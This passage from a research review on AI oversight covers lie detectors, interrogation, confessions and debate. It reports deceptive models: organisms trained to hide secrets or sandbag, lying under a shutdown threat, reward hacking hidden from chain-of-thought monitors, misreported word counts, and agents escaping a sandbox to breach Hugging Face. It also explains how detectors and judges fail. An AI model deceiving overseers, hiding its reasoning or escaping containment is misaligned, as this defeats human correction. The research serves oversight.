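| Which clues appear | Change perspective (Cognitive Interview); compare accounts against different evidence (SUE) | 91.3% | 83.5% |
| Clues added one at a time | Reveal evidence late (SUE); free account first (PEACE) | 83.0% | 78.8% |
| One clue replaced by a false one | False evidence (Reid) | 88.5% | 83.3% |

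The best earlier method in the comparison, which tests for particular texts, reached 75.5% on OpenLLaMA-7B. But the method in the first row of the table, which amounts to asking the same question repeatedly, did nearly as well on that model as any of the techniques borrowed from the police. Reordering the clues helped more on the larger model. On both models, revealing the clues gradually and planting a false one each did worse than reordering them.

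An auditor who wants to avoid false accusations might prefer changing which clues appear to reordering them. With the threshold set so that the method wrongly flagged only 1% of unknown names, reordering the clues caught 25% to 31% of the known names on OpenLLaMA-7B, while changing which clues appeared caught about 70%.

These results may depend a good deal on how Zhu and Yang constructed the unknown names. They joined halves of two real names and took each clue from a different Wikipedia page, whereas the clues for a known person all came from one article. A model could reply more consistently about the known people because their clues fit together, even if those people were not in its training data. Qwen's replies sometimes described the clues for an invented name as seemingly random. A better comparison would use real people who were absent from the training data and give coherent clues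 about each.

Zhu and Yang decided against a live interview, in which each question depends on the last reply. Such conversations are hard to reproduce or compare, and one early mistake by the model can misdirect all the later questions. The drawback is that their interviewer can't follow up on a suspicious answer.

### Errors that stay consistent

A model that holds a false belief may answer every related question in line with it. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examinations, ChatGPT claimed that an octahedron has eight corners (it has six). Under questioning, it said that the shape has eight faces and 12 edges, with three edges meeting at each corner. These numbers can't all be right, because in any convex solid with flat faces, the corners minus the edges plus the faces must equal 2, and here they give 4. The examiner, which was also ChatGPT, failed to detect the contradiction and accepted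 the claim.

This was typical of the false claims the examiner accepted. In a hand-checked sample, the model gave other wrong answers in about 80% of the examinations where the examiner accepted a false claim, compared with about half of those where the examiner caught one.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, called an error self-consistent if a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 further attempts. Across models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, other errors became much rarer as size increased, but self-consistent ones stayed about as common or increased slightly. A standard check that measures how much repeated answers vary had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the other errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent ones. The definition almost guarantees that failure. The finding about size is more worrying, because self-consistent errors make up a growing share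 of the remaining errors as models get larger. Tran's experiments on persistent errors, described earlier, suggest the same.

Using a different model as the examiner should help, since it may not make the same error. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues trained a detector on the internal activity of one model as it read another model's answer. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions, the detector had an AUROC of 0.874 when it used Llama 3.1-70B's activity, compared with 0.825 when it used Qwen's own. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) argues that existing methods already get nearly all they can from a model's agreement with itself, and suggests adding a second model. When two models disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which.

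### Contradictions from honest models

Honest models also contradict themselves. GPT-3 correctly claimed that Cristiano Ronaldo joined Manchester United in 2003. When the examiner asked which club he joined that year, the model named Sporting CP, his previous club. When asked for proof, it said that Sporting had released official documents. The examiner then rejected the true claim.

Some errors come from how strictly the examiner reads a claim. ChatGPT rejected the claim that Ben Findon wrote the song "I'm in the Mood for Dancing", because the replies named two co-writers. Yet it accepted that Lee Daniels was "the producer" of the film *Precious*, although the replies listed six producers. The benchmarks counted both claims as correct.

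Chance errors add up over an examination. With one examination per claim, ChatGPT wrongly rejected 18% of its true claims on PopQA. It asked roughly seven questions per examination, so if any contradiction led to a rejection, chance contradictions on fewer than 3% of questions would be enough to explain that figure.

Rewording a question can produce contradictions at a much higher rate. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, gave 13 models several versions of each question and turned off random variation in the replies. Overall accuracy usually changed by no more than about five points, but up to 47% of the sets of rewordings produced conflicting results. Human annotators agreed that 92% to 98% of the rewordings they checked had exactly the same meaning, so a few conflicts may come from rewordings that changed the question.

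Faghih and colleagues' design provides the control an examiner needs. The overseer takes claims known to be true and asks the original question in several carefully checked wordings, instead of asking probing questions. The resulting contradictions show how often an honest model would fail the examination because of wording alone. Repeating one wording in new chats, with the usual randomness left on, separately measures the effect of chance. Cohen and colleagues counted wrongly rejected claims but ran neither control, so their figures don't show how many of those rejections came from chance, wording or the examiner's own mistakes.

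Passing these controls doesn't make a contradiction a sign of falsehood. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, asked three small models for the probability of a claim and, separately, of its opposite. The two should add up to 1, but for one model, Qwen3-4B, they averaged 1.18 across more than 2,000 cases. Across all three models, the mismatch was two to ten times larger than the change from rewording a claim without altering its meaning, and it persisted under repeated sampling. An examiner who asks about opposites could therefore catch these models in a contradiction whether or not the original claim was true, so the overseer should also try the examiner's actual questions on claims known to be true. Imel and Qi also point out that a model that always answers 50% is perfectly consistent, so agreement alone proves just as little.

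A control can also show that an incentive leads models to contradict themselves. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) had models secretly choose an object from a short list. After a few questions, the researchers copied the conversation and asked each copy whether a different object was the chosen one. A model that denied every object had contradicted itself. None of the three models did this when the instructions contained only the rules. When the instructions added that losing meant being shut down, Gemini 2.5 Flash denied every object in 27% of games and Qwen3-235B in 42%, while GPT-4o still never did.

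The questions were the same in both conditions, so neither chance nor wording can easily explain the increase. But the models may not have been lying about a fixed choice. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar game in which a model switched from a polar bear to a panda partway through, while every answer it gave remained true of both animals. If each copy of a threatened model switches objects when asked about the one it had chosen, the copies will deny every object without any of them denying its current choice.

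## Asking models whether they lied or misbehaved

An overseer who suspects that a model has lied can ask it. To learn how reliable the answer is, researchers have to question both honest models and liars. For honest models, they can count how often a model that nobody has trained to misbehave says it misbehaved anyway. Liars are harder to find. In *Did you lie?*, a June 2026 study for the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney and colleagues found little evidence that most model organisms (models built with a known flaw or secret) hold the beliefs they are meant to hide.

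### Models trained to lie that may not be lying

Suppose researchers train a model to say that the sky is green. If it still believes that the sky is blue, it is lying. But the training may have changed its belief, or the model may have learned to say the sentence by reflex, without any sense that it is false. Its words are the same in all three cases. A perfect lie detector would flag only the lie, so researchers who assumed that the model was always lying would wrongly think the detector had missed lies in the other two cases.

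The creators of three of the seven model families that Cooney and colleagues surveyed had checked only that the models behaved as intended. One of those three families was trained to sandbag, or do badly on purpose, and its creators wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". The best evidence of real beliefs came from models trained to assume that all users are women, or that all are men, while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. But one model trained to think its users were female treated them as male 23% of the time in new situations.

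Cooney and colleagues therefore built 13 models from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. They described a secret behaviour in written instructions and told the model to deny it. The original model then answered about 2,000 questions under those instructions, reasoning in writing before each reply, and GPT-5.5 made small corrections. The researchers then deleted the instructions and trained the model on the corrected answers, so that it would keep the secret without being instructed to. One of the resulting models deliberately gets maths questions wrong when they are in English, but not when they are in another language.

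To check for beliefs, the researchers discarded replies whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the secret. But a model trained on such reasoning might write it without holding the belief, so they also set new tasks in which the secret mattered but nobody asked about it, such as the French translation described earlier or a hedge-fund interview puzzle with a maths problem hidden in it. The gender models acted on their trained belief in 60% of these tasks when built on the older Qwen and 78% when built on the newer one. The best earlier model in the comparison did so in 49%. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of the new problems. Even a model with a firm belief might not reach 100%, since it could often answer well without using it.

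This kind of checking limits what the test can show, because proving that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build a test only from lies that at least one method can expose. A model that never revealed its belief anywhere would fail the check and be left out of the test, even though overseers most need to catch that kind of lying.

### Four detectors, two of them with follow-up questions

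Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on their models. For comparison, they instructed 31 ordinary models to lie about trivia questions that the models had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Half of these instructions also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies classified as honest, so guessing scores 0.5.

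| Detector | What it examines | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Internal activity during the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Internal activity while answering "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated Questions | Leaning towards yes or no on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Reasoning judge | Written reasoning and reply | 0.95–0.97 | 0.82 |

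The judge's score on instructed lies is for the two Qwen models before their training. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models when the lies were instructed. But three of them did much worse on trained lies, and two of those three scored at or near chance.

The Did-You-Lie probe is a small classifier that looks for patterns in a model's internal activity when the model is asked whether it lied in its last message. Cooney and colleagues trained it on models that were honest, models that lied and then confessed, and models that lied and then denied it. Because the probe uses the activity as the model says yes or no, rather than the answer itself, it can in principle detect a lie that the model denies. Asking instead whether the answer was honest or truthful lowered the median score on instructed lies only from 0.82 to 0.79, so the wording made little difference, at least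 among these three versions.

The Unrelated Questions detector follows a suspected lie with 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with it or with lying. A classifier then looks for a pattern in how strongly the model favors yes or no. This works if lying changes a model's answers to other questions, as it seems to when someone has just told the model to lie.

To find out why the scores fell, the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret as an instruction instead of training it in. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on that model, so the training probably caused its lower score on the trained version. The Apollo probe and Unrelated Questions scored about 0.5 on the instructed model, so they couldn't handle this kind of secret even when it wasn't trained in.

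The threshold also explains part of the failure. Cooney and colleagues set each of these three detectors to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies. On the trained models, the Apollo probe had an AUROC of 0.75, so it ranked a lie above an honest reply three times in four. But its accuracy was only 0.52, because the threshold was wrong for these models. An auditor with examples of known lies could move the threshold, but nobody has such examples for an aim that is still secret.

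Giving auditors deeper access to a model helps them detect lies only up to a point. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained lie detectors for four open models. Most of the benefit came from the first layer of internal activity the auditor could see, and more access sometimes didn't help with kinds of lie the detector hadn't been trained on. Their data came from a public collection of model lies, which may contain errors. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check one part of that collection, it disagreed with the official answer in 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest.

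### Why the judge that reads reasoning did best

The reasoning judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, read the whole exchange, including the model's reasoning but not any instructions to lie, and rated its confidence that the model was lying. Its score of 0.82 on trained lies is partly an artefact of selection, because Cooney and colleagues kept only replies whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief. For example, the judge can easily spot a lie when the model's private reasoning says that it knows the user is female and should deny it.

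The judge relied heavily on the models' written reasoning. On instructed lies by Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning, the judge scored only 0.53, while the Apollo probe scored 0.84. The judge could tell that an answer was wrong but had little evidence of whether the model knew it was wrong.

A model that planned its reasoning with a reader in mind could also mislead the judge. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) offers some reassurance, since it found that leading models had little ability to control what they wrote in their reasoning. But Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more of this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew it at release because the test didn't exist yet.

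Cooney and colleagues conclude such detectors may still be useful as one tool among several. They don't think any current detector can support a claim like "there is a 95% chance that this model has no hidden goal", which is the kind a safety case would need.

### Admissions from models with nothing to admit

Models, like people, sometimes make false confessions. Cooney and colleagues asked three models 40 questions about each of four hidden traits, such as fabricating citations or self-promotion. None of the models had been trained to have these traits. Llama 3.3 70B admitted to each trait in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, while the two Qwen models did so in 0% to 2.5%.

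Suppose an overseer thinks a model has a 10% chance of having one of these traits, and assume a model with the trait would admit it 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have the trait and 80 of them admit it. At a false-confession rate of 20%, 180 of the 900 models without the trait also confess to it, so only 80 of the 260 confessions are true. The table compares this result with the one at the higher Qwen rate.

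| False-confession rate | Likelihood ratio of an admission | Chance of the trait after an admission | Chance of the trait after a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 31% | 2.7% |
| 2.5% | 32 | 78% | 2.2% |

An admission from a model like Llama is therefore more likely to be false than true, while one from a model like Qwen would be fairly strong evidence. Denials look equally reliable in both rows only because of the assumption that models with the trait admit it 80% of the time. If those models had learned to conceal the trait and admitted it only 20% of the time, the chance that Llama has it would stay at 10% whether it admitted or denied it.

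These rates are per question, so an overseer who asks many questions will hear more false confessions. The newer Qwen model falsely admitted each of the four traits once in 40 questions. An overseer who asked all 40 and treated any admission as proof would have wrongly concluded that it had all four. As with the contradictions that a debater picks out of ten tries, the overseer needs to look at the share of admissions and compare it with the share from a model known not to have the trait.

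In another set of questions, Llama's answers seemed to depend on the adjective. It answered yes to "Do you have a hidden objective?" and no to "Do you have a secret objective?" A version of Llama trained to exploit flaws in the reward models that score its answers gave the same two replies. Cooney and colleagues list eleven questions to which the trained version should have answered yes. It did so for three of them, and Llama without that training did so for four, so an overseer comparing the two would have had slightly more reason to suspect the wrong model.

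The trained version's denials may have been honest mistakes. Cooney and colleagues think Llama is poor at introspection, meaning it can't reliably report facts about itself. This ability varies a good deal between models. When asked eleven questions about sandbagging, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B gave six false confessions, while Gemma 3 27B and two open models from OpenAI gave none.

### An invented confession

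An innocent model can confess to a sinister aim that it has made up. One did so when Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) tested a way to get round a model's concealment in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The 14 teachers were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a hidden quirk, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests, and each trained not to admit it. The students were copies of the ordinary Llama, trained on a teacher's answers to everyday requests. The researchers hoped that a student would pick up the quirk more readily than the habit of hiding it.

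They then asked teachers and students 50 questions, such as what made them different from other AI assistants, under three sets of instructions.

| Instructions to the model | Teachers that confessed | Students that confessed |
|---|---|---|
| You are a model called PRISM-4 | 4% | 16% |
| You have a secret goal and should be open about it | 7% | 40% |
| You have a specific goal and must never deny it | 22% | 65% |

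The percentages are averages over the 14 quirks. The students' figures are slightly inflated, since each is the highest score among 35 versions saved during training. But the researchers estimated that 35 tries would raise the teachers' score only from 22% to about 26%.

As a control, Prasanna and colleagues trained a student on answers from a Llama model with no quirk. Under the strictest instructions, they asked the student what it would admit in a simulation where honesty had no consequences. It replied that its goal was to replicate itself and accumulate data at users' expense, and that it might slip errors into a conversation to keep it going. Nobody had trained it to do any of this, but the instructions had forbidden it to deny having a goal, and the question presupposed that it had something to admit. The researchers found that the details of its invented goals depended largely on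 the question, though most were about holding users' attention or collecting data.

These inventions rarely matched a real quirk. For 12 of the 14 quirks, at most 1.5% of the control's answers looked like a confession. The two exceptions, at 16.5% each, were seeking an emotional bond with users and promoting itself, because they resemble the goals that the control tended to invent. Students that really had those two quirks confessed 100% and 97% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 6. Students trained to become much more peppy as a conversation goes on confessed more than 80% of the time, which gives a ratio above 50. A confession to something odd and specific is therefore much better evidence than a confession to wanting engagement.

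But an overseer doesn't usually know which quirk to look for. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read 50 of the control's answers without a list of possible quirks, it correctly concluded in only 18% of trials that there was no hidden behaviour. It reached the same conclusion about the ordinary Llama in 8% of trials under the strictest instructions and in about half under the milder ones. The researchers had warned Sonnet that an innocent model would still invent a goal, but they had also told it to commit to the most likely behaviour even on weak evidence, which probably encouraged false accusations.

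True confessions contained errors as well. One teacher gave researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback, but its student often confessed to favouring all AI safety researchers. Another teacher hid messages about AI welfare in lists of data. Its student often mentioned putting such lists in its replies, but sometimes said they were there to help developers find bugs. When a model admits to doing something, overseers should be slower to believe its explanation of why than the admission itself.

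The method also has limits as an auditing tool. Students built on a much smaller Llama confessed only 18% of the time under the strictest instructions. When the teachers had learned to conceal their quirks through a different training method, their students confessed in 7% of answers. Prasanna and colleagues suspect that those teachers had lost much of their awareness of the quirk. If so, their students had little knowledge to inherit.

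### Questions about known falsehoods and known acts

Researchers can question models about falsehoods the models already tell, instead of planting secrets in them. Developers in China train their models to avoid or misstate politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) gave two Qwen3 models 90 questions on such subjects and compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model. The Qwen models sometimes answered correctly, so they had at least some of the information.

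After each answer, the researchers asked the same model to check it. In one version, they presented the answer as another model's work and asked whether it was accurate. In the other, they asked the model to confess whether it had made "any factually inaccurate or biased statements" in its last response.

The models were good at judging the answers when the answers seemed to come from someone else, and were close to the accuracy of an uncensored model. Asking for a confession worked reasonably well on the larger model, with 32 billion parameters, but produced more false positives. The smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones, so its confessions were evidence that the answers were true.

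The confession question may be partly to blame, since it also asks about bias, and a model could sincerely think an accurate answer is biased. The researchers also left out answers on which their measures of truthfulness disagreed, so both methods might do worse on borderline cases. Still, an overseer who mainly wants to know whether an answer is false can give it back to the model without saying who wrote it.

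A correct answer on one occasion doesn't prove that a censored model was lying when it gave a false answer on another, because it may have believed the false answer at the time. The model's ability to judge the same text well shortly afterwards is better evidence of lying, but the model may not have worked out the error until it was asked to look for one.

Casademunt and colleagues got more truthful answers by changing the text before the question or training the model further than by asking for honesty or a confession. Putting 16 unrelated questions with truthful answers before the sensitive one made the models' answers considerably more honest, and putting ordinary chat there also helped. Training the smaller model on general examples of honesty, none about the censored subjects, raised the share of facts that appeared across ten answers from 26% to 73%. Since the examples contained none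 of those facts, the model must already have contained them.

Developers sometimes know what a model did and want to know why. An admission then tells them nothing new about the act, but a denial shows that the model's reports about itself are unreliable, whether because it is hiding something or because it doesn't know what it did. Outside investigators may not be able to question the model at all. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not question the main model involved.

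An interview might not have settled the motive anyway, because the models in the distillation study readily invented reasons. But investigators could have put the same questions to a similar model that had taken no part in the break-in. If both models gave an explanation equally often, it would have been little evidence of why the first model broke in.

### Training models to confess

Developers can try to train models to report their own misconduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering a user, the model receives another message requesting a confession. In the confession, it lists the instructions it should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the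 original answer.

OpenAI's researchers compare rewarding a model for confessing to an "anonymous tip line" in a passage that Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes on his blog. A model that cheated can earn a reward for confessing and still keep the reward it got by cheating. That removes an obvious reason to hide the cheating. In OpenAI's tests, the model often confessed to things that its answer had concealed. In one test, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model decided in its reasoning to approximate, then wrote "(12)" after an opening sentence of 11 words. It later confessed that it had not met the requirement.

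Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the false-negative rate averaged 4.4%. OpenAI counts a false negative when the model breaks an instruction and then doesn't confess. The rate appears to be a share of all cases, not just those with violations, so the share of violations the model failed to report depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be 8.8% if the model misbehaved in half of the cases and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth. Because the tests were meant to cause violations, the true figure is probably closer to 8.8%.

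An overseer also needs to know the rate of false confessions, since a model that confessed after every answer would never miss a violation. OpenAI says errors in confessions are typically benign and usually come from confusion, but it emphasizes missed violations.

In another experiment, OpenAI used a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions, so that the trained model could fool it. The answers got worse, but the judge rated them more highly. The confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed to nearly 100% of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that an honest report backed by evidence is easier to produce than an invented story that will convince a judge.

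That seems plausible when the evidence is in the conversation, as with a word count. It is less obvious for a hidden aim, because the judge may have nothing to check the confession against, and a plausible invention could earn the same reward as the truth. The experiment was also small by OpenAI's standards, and the company calls it a proof of concept. OpenAI says that when the model failed to confess, it had usually misunderstood the instruction or not noticed its mistake, so making it more willing to confess would not fix those failures.

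### Training that makes a model stop mentioning its shortcuts

Punishing a model for what it reveals can have the opposite effect. In October 2026 Google described a small training run, not part of any released model, that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score without properly doing the task) to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training. Anyone judging the model by its own account would have thought the problem was going away.

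In the solutions themselves, however, features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop in mentions, although this is a single small case, and features associated with hacking are only an indirect measure of how often the model hacked.

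Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic has also made this mistake several times, by accident ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning). It adds that Anthropic's case for the safety of its models didn't rely much on reading that reasoning. An overseer who does rely on it, as Cooney and colleagues' most accurate detector did, would need to know whether any training had penalised what the model wrote there.

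A model may stop disclosing misbehaviour in its reasoning even if only its final output is penalised. In the toy experiments of *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised models only for mentioning in their final output that they had cheated. The models also stopped mentioning it in their reasoning, even when it was relevant to the task. If larger models behave the same way, a developer who trains a model not to say incriminating things to users could also remove evidence that a later questioner would look for.

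## How questioning affects the judge in debate and consultancy

When an overseer questions a model, the answers can also change the overseer's mind, for better or worse. This is the main danger in debate and consultancy, where experts try to influence the judge's verdict. A good question may bring out the deciding fact, but it also shows the expert what the judge is unsure about, which helps a dishonest expert decide what to say next.

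### Hidden stories at New York University

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues described earlier, only the experts had read the story. The stories were science fiction, averaging about 28,000 characters, and the researchers chose questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time. The judge had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. A consultant could write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater, so the judge had the same reading limit per round in consultancy as in debate.

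Nineteen people took part as experts and judges, including 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team. On each turn, the judge could ask questions and had to state a probability for each answer, which the experts could see. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Before that deduction, a judge who finished 80% sure of an answer scored −0.32 if it was right and −2.32 if it was wrong. Judges therefore did best by reporting what they believed and stopping once another round was unlikely to teach them much.

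The accuracy figures given earlier, 84% for debate and 74% for consultancy, come from 96 consultancies and 154 debates between people. Consultancies averaged 4.0 rounds and revealed 5.8% of the story, compared with 2.7 rounds and 3.5% for debates. Judges in consultancy therefore had more chances to ask questions and saw more evidence, but still made more mistakes.

Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. If half the consultants were dishonest, as the design intended, judges must have believed about 88% of the honest ones. Judges were therefore only about 2.2 times as likely to believe an honest consultant as a dishonest one, while in debate they were about 5 times as likely to side with the honest debater as with the dishonest one.

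In 52% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent could have quoted the missing passage. Careful questioning extracted such evidence in some consultancies, but Michael and colleagues expect this to become harder as experts get better at hiding evidence or have more material to hide it in. Debates tended to fail for other reasons. In 46% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

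The advantage of debate disappeared when GPT-4 played the experts. Human judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used, and it lied unconvincingly. Judges were right 87% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that catching GPT-4 in a clumsy lie clearly showed the judge that its answer was wrong, whereas an honest consultant could not fully remove the judge's doubts.

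*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a different result with a stronger AI expert. The experiment used similar stories, but GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each argument and software picked the most persuasive. Human judges were wrong in 12% of the debates and 22% of the consultancies. The earlier study may have found no difference because GPT-4 was a weak advocate.

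Michael and colleagues compare debate to adversarial litigation, in which each side's lawyer argues as hard as the rules allow. The hope is that each will bring out evidence the other would leave out. Critics of litigation object that the more skilful lawyer can win regardless of the truth, that prosecutors often have more resources, and that lawyers spring hidden evidence on each other and distort what witnesses say. Two copies of the same model have equal skill, and a long debate is much cheaper than a long trial. But using copies does not stop both sides from slanting the facts.

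The main alternative is an inquisitorial system, in which a neutral magistrate gathers and presents the evidence. An AI magistrate would already have to be reliably truthful, and researchers are studying debate because they don't know how to guarantee that.

### Judges who already have an opinion

The New York judges had not read the stories they were asked about, so they had no reason to favour either answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) instead used claims about COVID-19. The study recruited 34 people with mainstream views of the disease and 34 sceptics. Both groups judged whether claims were true before and after hearing from GPT-4o, in 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions. Each session had three rounds in which the judge could ask questions. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0%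 with consultancy.

Consultants were persuasive whether or not they were right. Judges who started with the wrong answer switched 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the right one, and judges who started with the right answer switched 51% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. A judge's switch was therefore only weak evidence that the consultant was right, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.5.

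*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) used less familiar topics, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The study included 507 people across five experiments, with 92 in the main debate condition and 80 in consultancy. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance, but these judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

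Break and repair rates describe a judge's answers as well as they describe a model's. The published figures allow both to be worked out for Carro and colleagues' judges and for the mainstream judges in the COVID-19 experiment:

| Judges and method | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, mainstream judges, debate | 13% | 43% |
| COVID-19, mainstream judges, consultancy | 36% | 42% |
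| Science and technology, debate | 11% | 35% |
| Science and technology, consultancy | 44% | 41% |

In both experiments, consultancy corrected about as many wrong answers as debate did. Debate did better because judges kept far more of their right answers. With an opponent present, a judge who is already right is likely to hear a good reason to keep their answer. In Carro and colleagues' consultancies, judges abandoned right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate, so whether they changed their minds depended very little on whether they were right.

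The COVID-19 sceptics gained less from having a second expert. They finished at 69.0% with debate and 64.3% with consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

The science and technology results also call for some caution, because the final scores for debate and consultancy differ by only about 9 points, which chance could produce in groups of this size. The consultancy group started with more people who held the correct general belief about the topic, and no outside expert checked the statements. The improvement within the debate group is better supported, since 19 people switched to the right answer and only 4 switched away from it.

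### Overseers who expect the model to be right

People overseeing a good model usually expect it to be right, so they risk confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues told participants that a model was correct most of the time, but not always. In the first of two studies, 192 people discussed difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 known to answer 75% of them correctly. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

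Reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but not more accurate overall. The model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so even a small loss of accuracy on the rest could cancel the gain. An overseer who cares most about catching errors might still find the method worthwhile.

In the second study, participants researched the model's answers online, some with guidance from the model on how to check its claims. Participants with and without this guidance became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. The research didn't protect them from the model's influence, perhaps because they searched for support for an answer they had already read.

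Recchia and colleagues argue that researchers should compare any oversight method to simple deference. Someone who accepts every answer from a model that is right 75% of the time will also be right 75% of the time, without asking anything.

### AI judges

Developers can't afford to pay people to judge every answer, so they would like weaker models to do it. Khan and colleagues tested this with stories hidden from the judge. The best AI judge scored 76% with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% with no help. Debate helped a lot, but the judge had no other way to learn what was in the story.

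*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested nine sets of questions, including some in which judge and experts saw the same material. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the experts, and the judges were either the same model or weaker ones. Debate consistently beat consultancy. When only the experts could read a source article, most judges also did better with debate than when answering alone. When everyone had the same information, debate gave little or no benefit over answering alone, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse when judging a debate between copies of itself.

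Carro and colleagues gave AI judges the same science and technology debates that they had prepared for people. These were the results when the judges received no instructions about what to believe:

| AI judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
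| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these models probably knew many of the facts from their training data, so the debaters could teach them little but had many chances to mislead them. Gemma, a very small model, ended up no better than chance.

Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o judges the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. With debate, these judges scored 78.5%, compared with 70.1% for the people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. The judges scored 78.5% when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't, so knowing about the judge didn't help the dishonest side overall. But nobody had trained these debaters to exploit what they knew.

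### Whether the judge's own questions help

All this evidence compares one expert with two, or some help with none, so it doesn't show what the judge gains by asking questions. Khan and colleagues came closest to measuring that. In their static debates, human judges read a finished transcript and chose an answer. In their interactive debates, the judge could comment or ask questions after each round. Accuracy was identical, which surprised the researchers because the questions let judges steer the debate towards whatever they were unsure about.

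This may be because the opposing debater already challenges weak claims. The opponent has read the story and knows which claims are weak, whereas the judge can only guess. Still, the experiment divided 953 human judgments among four conditions, so it could have missed a difference of a few points. With AI judges, adding questions from GPT-4-Turbo to the debates slightly lowered accuracy.

Khan and colleagues also ran static and interactive consultancies. In the static version, GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant, and a human judge then read the exchange and chose an answer. In the interactive version, the judge asked the questions. Judges did not do significantly better or worse with the model's questions than with their own. The experiment had no consultancy without questions, so it can't show whether either set of questions was better than none.

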